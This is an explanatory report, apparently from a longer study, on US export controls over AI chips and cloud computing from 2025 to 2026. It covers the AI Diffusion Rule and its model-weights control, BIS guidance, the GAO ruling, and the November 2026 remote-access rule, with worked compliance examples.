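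If the company chose the smaller plan and wanted its first shipment on December 1, 2025, it would have to notify BIS by June 4, 180 days earlier. It would have to give 60 days' notice before moving chips there from India. The site could operate without meeting the main security standards before January 15, 2026, but the company would have to commit to meeting them by that date.

Once the data center opened, a customer that rented all 75,000 chips at 40% utilization would reach 10^26 operations in 39 days. The company would have to prevent such training if the customer planned to keep the model's weights private. The customer's nationality would not matter, because the training would take place outside the allied group. The restriction covered training "in whole or in part," so the company would also have to refuse an American developer that wanted to use the site for part of a larger training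 run, though the developer could rent the company's chips in Ireland instead.

### The control on model weights

The rule was BIS's first control on model weights. It created a new classification, 4E091, and required a license to send controlled weights to any country. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, and BIS reasoned that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so a single loss might be permanent.

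BIS would normally refuse this license to companies headquartered outside the allied group. Companies headquartered inside it needed no license and could store the weights in any country outside the embargoed group if the data center met the main security standards.

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from the 2023 order, but BIS dropped the condition on cluster size and gave more detailed instructions for counting. Its worked example, for a simple network, counts six operations for each weight and each piece of training data. By the same formula, a language model with 400 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion pieces of text, would be above the threshold:

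6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Developers also had to count the operations used for fine-tuning and, in some cases, for producing synthetic training data. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single unpublished model, the developer had to add the operations used to produce that data and to train that model. Otherwise, a developer could have avoided the control by training a small model largely on a large one's answers. A cloud provider cannot tell from the number of chips a customer rents whether the customer's training data came from another model.

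The control excluded any model whose weights the developer had published, because BIS judged that the benefits of such models still outweighed the risks. It also excluded most models adapted from published ones. An adapted model could come under the control only if the additional training took more than 25% of the operations used to train the original model and also more than a fixed number of operations, which is 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulation and 2 × 10^25 in the preamble.

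The other exclusion exempted any private model whose developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. Each major open release could therefore have raised the threshold. BIS saw no point in controlling weights that were less useful than those anyone could download, but the exclusion made it even harder for a provider to know whether a customer's model was controlled.

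Efficient training would also have weakened the control. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, so the control could have missed them unless the rules on artificial data added enough operations to the count. In January 2025, BIS acknowledged that better measures of a model's abilities might appear and said it would consider them.

The control also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad on American-controlled chips. The company would need a license or an exception to transfer them to anyone else, even within its own country.

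### A Brazilian customer in Virginia

Renting out chips in the United States was still not an export under the Diffusion Rule. To deal with foreign customers of American data centers, BIS added to its list of "red flags," warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. Red flag 28 applies when a cloud provider helps train a controlled model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the allied group.

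Suppose a Brazilian company sets up a subsidiary in Delaware, which rents 60,000 H100s in Virginia for 60 days. At 40% utilization, the chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The subsidiary plans to keep the weights private, and no open model is as good.

The provider would have to ask whether the customer intended to send the weights abroad. It would not have to report this training run, though the 2024 draft would probably have required that.

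If the subsidiary planned to use the model only in the United States, training could go ahead. If it wanted to send the weights to São Paulo, either the provider or the subsidiary would need to apply for a license, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS warned that a provider that did not ask about the subsidiary's plans would have "aided and abetted" the violation if the subsidiary exported the weights without a license.

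The provider would therefore share responsibility for something that happened after training, although it did not control the finished model. This gave it a reason to get a written answer before renting out the chips. If it ignored the red flag, officials could have treated that as knowledge of the violation. But a customer could still lie, and BIS did not explain how far a provider had to investigate a plausible answer.

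Changing one fact in the example would change the result. A German parent could receive the weights without a license if it stored them securely, and a Brazilian parent could receive them if the subsidiary published them. If the Brazilian company rented the chips in its own name from a validated end user, that provider would need BIS's permission before training began.

The Delaware subsidiary might have avoided that last restriction. The guideline on training refers to a customer "headquartered outside" the allied group but, unlike the red flag and the allied certification, does not mention the customer's ultimate parent. A provider could have argued that a subsidiary run from Delaware was an American customer, but it would still have had to consider the red flag.

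### The debate before May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it needed a worldwide license requirement because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. It also thought American developers would need large clusters abroad to serve foreign customers, so it wanted to make those clusters safe rather than forbid them. By offering more chips to companies that met its security standards, it hoped to encourage others to meet them. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, supporters also thought the United States needed strict controls to preserve its lead in computing power.

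Anthropic backed the rule in April 2025 but asked for changes. It wanted BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 chips that a company could buy without a license, because smugglers could divide a large purchase among several buyers. For example, ten shell companies could each have certified that they were within the limit and together received 17,000 H100s in a year. To catch them, BIS would have had to notice the pattern in the certificates that exporters sent it.

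Before the rule was published, many in the technology industry warned that it would disrupt and harm American companies, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued in January 2025 that it would give much of the foreign cloud market to Chinese competitors. Those competitors would have needed enough advanced chips of their own to sell, and American controls on chipmaking equipment were meant to limit their supply. The danger was greater over several years, because a country that expected to reach its cap had a reason to start working with Chinese suppliers early.

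Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, objected that officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it covered technology already common in gaming computers. The claim about gaming computers was overstated, because BIS had kept an exception for chips that manufacturers did not design or market for data centers, and had extended it to every country outside the embargoed group. Finkle's complaint about secrecy was stronger, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, also criticized BIS for rushing out such a large change days before a new president took office. BIS invited comments until May 15, but it had already fixed the caps and started counting shipments against them in January.

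In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed as a compromise that the Trump administration keep the security standards and drop the numerical caps. He argued that the caps would make customers in the middle group doubt whether American companies could supply enough computing power as their needs grew. The proposal suited Microsoft, which could more easily accept strict security than a ceiling on sales, but it also had merit. It would have kept the ban on training controlled models, and chips are hard to smuggle out of a well-guarded data center. Without caps, though, BIS would have had less protection if a host government turned against the United States after companies had built very large clusters there.

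Governments disliked being left off the allied list. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on it, so a Polish cloud company faced limits that a German competitor did not. Two European commissioners responded in January that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. BIS let a government double its country's cap by giving assurances. Even then, Poland, a NATO ally, would have had less favorable terms than Ireland, which is not in NATO.

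Most countries in the middle group would not have come close to the caps. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* put the number of capped countries at about 120, which would give them a combined 6 million H100s before any increases or validated end users. The uniform cap mattered chiefly to countries planning very large data centers. The client alert named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose growing interest in American chips had helped prompt the rule.

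Critics also thought the rule favored the largest American cloud companies. SemiAnalysis suggested that it arguably simplified foreign expansion for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with approved providers overseas. Universal status suited companies that already had many chips at home, as the Malaysian example shows. But by the end of 2025, an American provider with only 200,000 H100s could have placed about 15,000 in Malaysia under universal status, compared with 100,000 under national status. The largest companies benefited more from being able to build in many countries with one approval and to spread the cost of security over more data centers.

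The rule would have required BIS to track chips in most of the world, vet data-center operators and negotiate with their governments. BIS expected it to add only 800 submissions to its existing workload. This estimate seems low for a worldwide license requirement with several new certificates and reports. It also gives little indication of how BIS would investigate false answers.

By mid-May 2025, the official docket listed 67 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), far fewer than the nearly 500 on the 2024 draft. In January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) had advised the law firm's clients to develop their compliance procedures because the firm expected the policy aims behind the rule to keep motivating officials under Trump.

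## Revocation, non-enforcement and guidance, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The other measures had different outcomes, which the table lists.

| Measure | What happened to it | Did it ever make cloud providers report customers' training runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Trump left it in place when he revoked Biden's order | No, it concerned identity checks |
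| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | No, it told the Commerce Department to propose such a duty |
| Proposed rule of January 2024 | The department never issued a final version | No |
| Proposed rule of September 2024 | The department never issued a final version | No, it concerned developers and cluster owners |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026 | No, it required other reports and restricted some training |

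### The orders and the unfinished proposals

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in an order that canceled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. On January 23 he signed another order, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. The White House argued that Biden's requirements burdened companies and would hold back innovation.

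The revocation removed the legal basis for the draft duty to report large training runs. IEEPA gives its powers to the president, and Biden had delegated them to the commerce secretary in the order that Trump revoked. The secretary could also no longer rely on that order to make foreign resellers check their customers.

Trump's order of January 2021 still required the department to make providers check the identity of their direct customers. In June 2025 he amended the 2015 order behind the cyber emergency but did not change the cloud provisions of the 2021 order. The department could therefore have dropped the AI reports and finished the rules for most of the identity checks.

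The September 2024 proposal on developers and cluster owners relied on the Defense Production Act, which still allowed the government to survey industry. BIS could therefore have pursued it without Biden's order, but the order of January 23 gave it little reason to. Since a proposed rule binds no one, formally withdrawing either proposal would make little difference to companies.

No cloud provider ever had a binding duty under these measures to report a foreign customer's training run. In the mandatory survey of January 2024, developers had to report only on their own models.

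### The announcement of May 2025

The Diffusion Rule was harder to undo because it had been law since January 13, 2025. Its legal authority came from the Export Control Reform Act, so revoking Biden's order did not affect it.

On May 13, two days before companies had to comply with most of its terms, BIS announced that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and, later, a replacement rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS gave no timeline for the replacement and did not describe its contents.

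The wording left some doubt about whether BIS had completed the rescission. The web page said the department had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated a day earlier said it had "initiated" one. The department later explained that it had only begun the process.

BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status." The diplomatic objection had clear support, since the European Commission had complained in January about the limits on most EU members. BIS gave no estimate of the rule's cost to support its economic objection, and many ordinary buyers would not have needed a license because the rule allowed each company 1,700 H100s a year without one.

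The announcement did not address BIS's earlier reason for requiring licenses worldwide, which was that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS accepted part of this reasoning in November 2026, when it required licenses for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries because buyers there might divert chips.

### When training for a Chinese customer needed a license

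BIS also published three guidance documents on May 13, 2025. In one, it warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. The other two concerned AI training and sales to data centers. The documents gave BIS's interpretation of existing regulations and did not create a new license requirement.

In its policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025) updated its earlier advisory opinions. The 2025 statement dealt specifically with models trained for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It covered military intelligence as well as weapons of mass destruction, whereas the 2009 opinion had made an exception only for certain weapons work. If a company knew that such a model would serve one of those purposes, it might need a license to do any of the following:

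- send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that it knew would use them for the training
- transfer chips already abroad, including by changing their use or user, knowing that they would be used for the training
- as a US person, provide support or services that might assist the training

The last item restricts what Americans do, whether or not a chip crosses a border. It could therefore apply to an American provider renting out machines in Virginia, which even the Diffusion Rule did not treat as an export.

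Having a Chinese customer did not by itself trigger the license requirement. For example, an American chip seller might supply a cloud provider in Malaysia that plans to rent the chips to a Chinese company. The policy statement would not require the seller to get a license if that company were an online retailer training a model to recommend products, but it probably would if the company worked for a military intelligence agency and the seller knew the model was for the agency.

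A Chinese laboratory training a general-purpose model is a harder case, because office workers might use the finished model to draft letters and an intelligence agency might use it to sort intercepted messages. The seller would have to judge whether a military use was highly probable. BIS noted that training has the "potential" to enable military uses but did not explain when that potential became a high probability. It also warned companies not to "self-blind," or deliberately avoid learning the facts.

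BIS also warned foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List if they trained models that could support these uses for customers in embargoed countries, even if they had not violated the export rules. Suppliers generally need a license to send a listed company goods covered by American export rules. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compared the threat to a "secondary sanction," which penalizes foreigners for dealings outside American jurisdiction. A foreign cloud provider that needs new American chips every year would have good reason to take the threat seriously.

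### Warning signs and checks on data centers

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for companies selling advanced chips. Several concern suspicious addresses, such as a home, a virtual office, or a building shared with a company under US sanctions. Others are a customer with almost no online presence, an unknown installation site, and a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the chips.

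Two of the flags would together cover most of the market, including almost any cloud company that has grown during the AI boom. One applies to a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the restrictions on China began. The other applies to a customer that received some before then and significantly more afterward. A seller would therefore need other evidence to tell whether a customer was smuggling chips.

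The guidance is also inconsistent about which Chinese customers a cloud provider should worry about. The table compares three of its provisions.

| Provision | Location of the customer's headquarters | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement | Any embargoed country or Macau | Training a model that the company knows will serve weapons or military intelligence |
| Recommended written assurance from a cloud provider | Any embargoed country or Macau | Training any AI model on advanced chips |
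| Red flag for a cloud provider that cannot rule out such users | China | Any use of the provider's services |

A provider could lawfully rent chips to a Chinese retailer and still be unable to give its supplier the assurance that BIS recommended. The supplier could then investigate and proceed if it found nothing wrong, but a cautious supplier might refuse the sale, which would in practice extend the guidance to customers that the law did not restrict.

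BIS recommended that chip sellers check new customers and cloud providers before a sale. The seller should find out when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. The customer should certify who will use the chips and for what. The data center should confirm in writing that it can operate the chips, and the seller should verify this by visiting the site or using independent auditors.

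Data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips deserved extra scrutiny. If each H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the threshold corresponds to:

10,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 7,700 chips

At 40% utilization, these could perform 10^25 operations in 38 days and 10^26 in a little over a year. The 2023 order's interim test would have covered only clusters at least about 13 times as large. Electrical capacity is also easier for an outsider to check than the number of operations a customer runs, because it depends on equipment that an inspector can see. But an inspector can't tell from electrical capacity who is using the chips, so the seller would still depend on what the provider said about its customers.

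### The burden compared with the Diffusion Rule

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that the May 2025 changes required more diligence but made it easier to work with countries that the Diffusion Rule would have limited. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* found the recommended checks similar to earlier BIS guidance, though aimed specifically at advanced chips. Both views can be right, because a familiar check takes more work when the seller has to apply it to a data center's customers as well as its owner.

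| | AI Diffusion Rule | Guidance of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Caps for most countries, with more for approved companies | No cap |
| Data-center security | FedRAMP High for approved companies, with annual outside assessments | No fixed standard |
| Reports to BIS | Twice a year from approved companies | None |
| Training above 10^26 operations | Approved companies needed permission in many cases | No limit based on size |
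| Checks on customers | Required, along with certifications | Recommended, but ignoring a red flag could be evidence of knowledge |

Under the Diffusion Rule, the American company discussed in the previous section could have installed only about 75,300 of the 100,000 H100s it wanted in its Malaysian data center. After May 2025, it could install all of them without a license, because Malaysia had not needed one before the rule. It could then rent the whole site to a Chinese company to train a commercial model. At 40% utilization, the customer would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, and the American company would not have to tell BIS.

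The guidance therefore placed a much lighter burden on large providers planning to build abroad. It was less helpful to small suppliers, which lost the certainty of a fixed allowance and had to interpret a long list of warning signs themselves. The government also received less information, because companies were to collect certificates and assurances but would normally keep them in their own files.

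BIS imposed firmer conditions on chips sold to China itself. In January 2026, it published a rule in the Federal Register replacing its general policy of refusing licenses with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. Applicants had to show that the recipient had adequate security, and the license conditions included customer checks and lists of remote users. A Chinese buyer under these licenses had stricter duties to identify its cloud customers than an American provider operating in Malaysia.

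### Eighteen months on the books

Meanwhile, the text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the federal code. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and create a "more streamlined framework." The agency sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal regulations. BIS had withdrawn the final rule by March 13, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

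On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged the way BIS set the rule aside by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. If so, the Congressional Review Act required the Commerce Department to send it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it took effect. Congress would then have had 60 days to disapprove it under special procedures.

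The department replied that the announcement was a first step toward a new regulation and only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026), GAO accepted this argument for the rescission because the department still had to write the regulation. It rejected the argument for the decision not to enforce, because that policy already applied to every company and the department had identified no further step that would make it final.

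The department also relied on a court test for when an agency's action is final. GAO answered that this test determines when a private party can sue, while the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress.

GAO then considered an exception for internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. It compared the announcement with a credit union regulator's decision to stop requiring some institutions to report income from overdraft fees. That decision had counted as a rule because removing the reporting duty substantially affected outsiders, and BIS had suspended licensing requirements as well as reporting requirements. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the department had weakened its case by predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

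GAO's reasoning is persuasive, because an instruction never to enforce a rule has almost the same effect on companies as repealing it. But GAO could not compel the department to enforce anything, and even if Congress had overturned the policy, officials could still have declined to pursue individual violations. Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18.

Exporters still faced some legal risk. According to Pillsbury, the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a later administration could in theory pursue a shipment that broke the unenforced rule. The company could argue that it had relied on a public announcement by the enforcing agency. This would be a strong defense, but Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

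### The gap over Chinese subsidiaries

BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure whether an older license requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there, even if the company was located in Germany or Malaysia. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the new worldwide license requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing.

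BIS took more than a year to settle the question. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a license for these companies. For instance, non-enforcement covered a sale to a German-owned data center in Malaysia but not one to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

The clarification also helped some data centers that had already received chips they should not have had. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explained that "bona fide operators" that otherwise complied with the export rules could keep using the chips until further notice. BIS did not define the term. The law firm also said it was still unclear whether a company could have more than one ultimate parent, which might matter for joint ventures.

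The guidance was less clear on whether exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia. These countries were not under an arms embargo, but the license requirement had applied to them since 2023. In its May 2025 guidance for chip sellers, BIS treated the requirement as still in force. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, the 2026 guidance applied non-enforcement to every destination except Macau and the embargoed countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places.

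### The formal rescission

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that also introduced new controls on remote access. In the same rule, BIS confirmed that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced."

The November rule removed the worldwide license requirement, several of the exceptions attached to it and the control on model weights. It also restored the earlier license requirements for countries such as Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identified two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept:

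- an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send controlled items to many countries for chip development and production without a license
- the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, under which American export controls can cover chips made abroad with American technology

The foreign direct product rule matters more to cloud providers. Many AI chips go directly from factories in Asia to data centers in other countries, and BIS needs authority over those chips to set conditions on their use.

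The 2024 validated end user program for data centers probably also survived, because BIS had created it in a separate rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) listed the program's later split into universal and national status among the Diffusion Rule's changes, so undoing those changes should restore the original program, with a single kind of approval. Pillsbury had also expected that a formal rescission could restore the regulations in force immediately before the Diffusion Rule. The November rule amends the part of the export regulations that contains the program, although its summary does not name the program. If the program is available again, it should be more useful than in 2024, because data centers in more countries now need licensed chips.

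## Bills in Congress and the November 2026 rule on remote access

By the time BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, Congress had spent more than two years trying to close the gap in the chip controls more directly, by letting the agency regulate chip rentals as well as shipments.

### Two bills on rented computing power

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the government control exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports), and changes of use or user within a foreign country (in-country transfers). The bill would add remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. BIS could then require a license to rent a chip to a foreign customer even if the chip stays in the United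 States.

The bill would give BIS this power but would not specify which customers to restrict or how much computing power to allow. It also would not require providers to report training runs. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but that Congress ended before the Senate voted on it. In January 2026 the House passed the bill again, by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In November BIS acted under the powers it already had from the 2018 act.

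The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 takes a milder approach by letting providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. The obstacle to such reports is the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 privacy law that respondents raised against the 2024 proposal. It bans providers from giving customer records to the government, with some exceptions. One covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, and another lets a provider protect its own rights or property. A provider that suspects a customer of training a model for a foreign army may not qualify under either. It can close the account, but it takes a legal risk if it tells officials whose account it was. Any bill that invites voluntary reports therefore has to make an exception for them in the 1986 law.

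Voluntary reports would give officials tips but not a complete record. A provider has little commercial reason to report a customer that pays on time, so officials could not treat a lack of reports as evidence that no large training run was taking place.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added section 744.24 to the export regulations. BIS issued it without advance notice or comment, as the 2018 act allows, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from embargoed countries. This includes any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau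 or Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster noted that China includes Hong Kong for export purposes. The rule applies to data centers in any foreign country, including Germany and Malaysia.

The control covers servers containing the chips, along with related software and technology. Suppliers can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. A foreign manufacturer that builds controlled American chips into its own servers still needs a license if it knows about the restricted use.

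BIS will review applications case by case, so officials can approve some services and attach conditions to them. This is more lenient than its usual policy of refusing licenses for the most powerful chips going to China.

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan plans to ship 5,000 H100s to a data center in Thailand. The operator has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory and the rest to Thai banks. The laboratory's share has a TPP of 15.8 million, above the limit. In its description of the control, BIS refers to chips "destined for use in data centers" that will provide such access. On that wording, the server maker needs a license for the whole shipment, including the 4,000 chips for the banks. A later shipment to the same building would need one too, even if the laboratory never used the new chips.

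The operator has a strong reason to turn the laboratory away, because a customer that rents a fifth of the chips could delay the delivery of all of them.

### The threshold in chips

To convert the limit to H100s, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a customer could rent that many for about $36,000 a day. A customer would need fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

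The cluster condition in Biden's 2023 order was about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That is 133 times the capacity in the new rule, or about 67 times if a provider counts 8-bit operations. The table compares the new rule's limit with others from the same period. The last two columns show how long a cluster of each size would need to train a model at 40% utilization.

| Limit | H100s | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
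|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.24 (2026) | 760 | 385 days | 10.5 years |
| One company's yearly purchases without a license under the Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | 172 days | 4.7 years |
| Data centers deserving extra scrutiny under the May 2025 guidance | 7,700 | 38 days | 380 days |
| Cluster condition in the 2023 order | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A customer that stays just below the new limit therefore can't train a model that takes 10^26 operations in any useful time. It could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is enough to train a capable model but is a small fraction of what the largest developers use.

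It is less certain whether operators must add several customers' rentals together. If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, each is below the limit, but their combined total is above it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power supplied to "an entity," while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and suggests that operators may want to separate the machines that serve such customers from the rest. A cautious operator would count the two rentals together.

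### Why a license needs a lower threshold than a report

Part of the difference comes from the rules for buying chips. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters already needed a license to send even one advanced chip to a company with its headquarters in an embargoed country. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of this requirement. If BIS had used the 2023 cluster condition, a Chinese company that could not buy one H100 could have rented 100,000. A limit of 760 is better understood as an allowance for ordinary business than as an estimate of what makes a model dangerous.

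The reporting duty would also have covered many more customers. Biden's order applied to foreign customers from every country, so a trigger of 760 chips would have required reports on universities and companies across Europe and Japan. Providers would have had to collect the details and officials to read them. The November rule does not cover those customers, so a low threshold takes much less work to apply.

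The two measures also concern different activities. Biden's officials wanted reports of unusually large training runs, while BIS now wants to limit the computing power available for "training or running" advanced models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a threshold high enough to cover only frontier training would have let a military contractor run a model at considerable scale without a license.

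A supplier also has to decide whether it needs a license before it ships the chips, when nobody yet knows how many operations the customer will run. It can apply a limit on capacity at that point because it can calculate the capacity from the contract. Such a limit also makes it harder for a customer to divide its work. To assemble the capacity in Biden's order without crossing the new limit anywhere, a company would need small clusters at 133 unconnected sites, and training one model across them would be extremely slow.

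Running a model is easier to split across data centers than training one, because each site can hold its own copy and answer requests separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated data centers and serve users from all of them. The rule therefore limits training more tightly than use.

### Linked data centers and later changes of use

The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data center, but section 744.24 adds up the capacity of "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

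Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company in one building and 100 more in another. Together the chips have a TPP of 12.6 million, which puts the operator over the limit if the buildings are linked. If it runs them as separate businesses with no shared work, the first building is under the limit with 11.1 million, and the second is far below it. Large cloud companies connect their sites so that work can move when one is full or fails, so most of their data centers in a region may count as a single data center.

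The rule also applies after delivery. If a data center receives chips for local customers and later begins to supply a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. This is true even if the current owner bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

The new rule applies to the chip, so BIS can do this without treating the rental itself as an export, which it had declined to do in 2009 and 2014. When a chip in Malaysia switches from serving local banks to serving a Chinese laboratory, its end use changes, and such a change within a foreign country can count as an in-country transfer. Wiley Rein concluded that the rule narrows the earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

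A new customer can therefore create a licensing problem for an operator years after the chips arrive. The operator needs to track who is renting and how much they rent, because a Chinese customer could start with 200 chips and grow past the limit through ordinary upgrades.

### The deadline for existing services

The data centers that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions."

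That threat is unusual because it concerns chips the data center hasn't bought yet, but it may still work well. An AI data center that can't replace its chips loses customers to competitors with newer ones, so an operator that expects to stay in business has reason to comply. An operator that plans to run its present machines until they wear out has much less to lose, at least from this part of the rule. The operator must also get the license by the deadline, so it depends on BIS to decide in time.

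An operator may also hesitate to apply because it will have to tell BIS about any remote access it has already given companies from these countries. Morrison Foerster reported that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave such access, so an operator may want its lawyers to work out how BIS regards that access before disclosing it.

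BIS made a separate and conditional allowance of 30 days for chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

### The exception for recommender systems

No license is necessary for "commercial recommender systems," such as the software that online retailers use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies use large numbers of AI chips for them, so the exception probably preserves much business for data centers in Southeast Asia.

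The exception is also the part of the rule that providers will find hardest to apply. They can use their billing records to check the threshold, which depends on the number and type of chips. But the exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, which providers usually can't see. Many of the relevant customers do both kinds of work. ByteDance, for instance, runs social media apps whose feeds depend on recommender systems and also develops general-purpose AI models.

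Suppose a company of this sort rents 5,000 H100s, using 4,500 for recommendations and 500 to develop a language model. If the exempt chips don't count, the other 500 have a TPP of 7.9 million and the provider needs no license. If the company moves another 300 chips to the language model overnight, the total rises to 12.6 million, but the provider still charges the company the same amount.

A provider could ask the customer to keep the two kinds of work on separate machines and to certify what each group does. It could also check network traffic, since a system that serves recommendations constantly exchanges data with users, while a language model in training does not. But companies also train their recommender systems, and from outside that may look much like any other training. The provider in the 2024 example had a similar problem estimating a customer's utilization, but its violation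 would have been a missing report. Here an error could put the provider in violation of a license requirement.

### What suppliers have to find out

BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. As under the 2024 draft, a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

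The questions cover more companies than the license requirement does. A Singapore company that is 30% owned by a Chinese investor should prompt inquiries, but the supplier needs a license only if the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country. This closes one gap in the 2021 and 2023 orders, which counted a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary as a US person, because the November rule's license requirement depends on the subsidiary's parent.

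A developer that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no parent company in China could also fall outside the requirement, even if its founders, staff and customers stay the same.

On paper, the rule is hard to evade through resellers because it covers "direct or indirect access." A data center that rents 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian reseller therefore has to consider who the reseller's customers are. In practice, the data center will probably ask the reseller for a written assurance, and the chip seller will ask the data center for another. Each company's knowledge then depends on the next company's honesty. BIS had already required similar checks for chips sold to China itself, under license terms in the Federal Register (2026).

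A licensing system has a privacy advantage over the 2024 reporting duty. A customer that wants the service has a reason to consent to the provider sending its details to BIS, and consent is one of the exceptions in the Stored Communications Act. But the government gets those details only if somebody applies for a license. If a provider refuses every Chinese customer above the limit, BIS may learn nothing about who was trying to rent the chips or why.

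### Data centers in the United States

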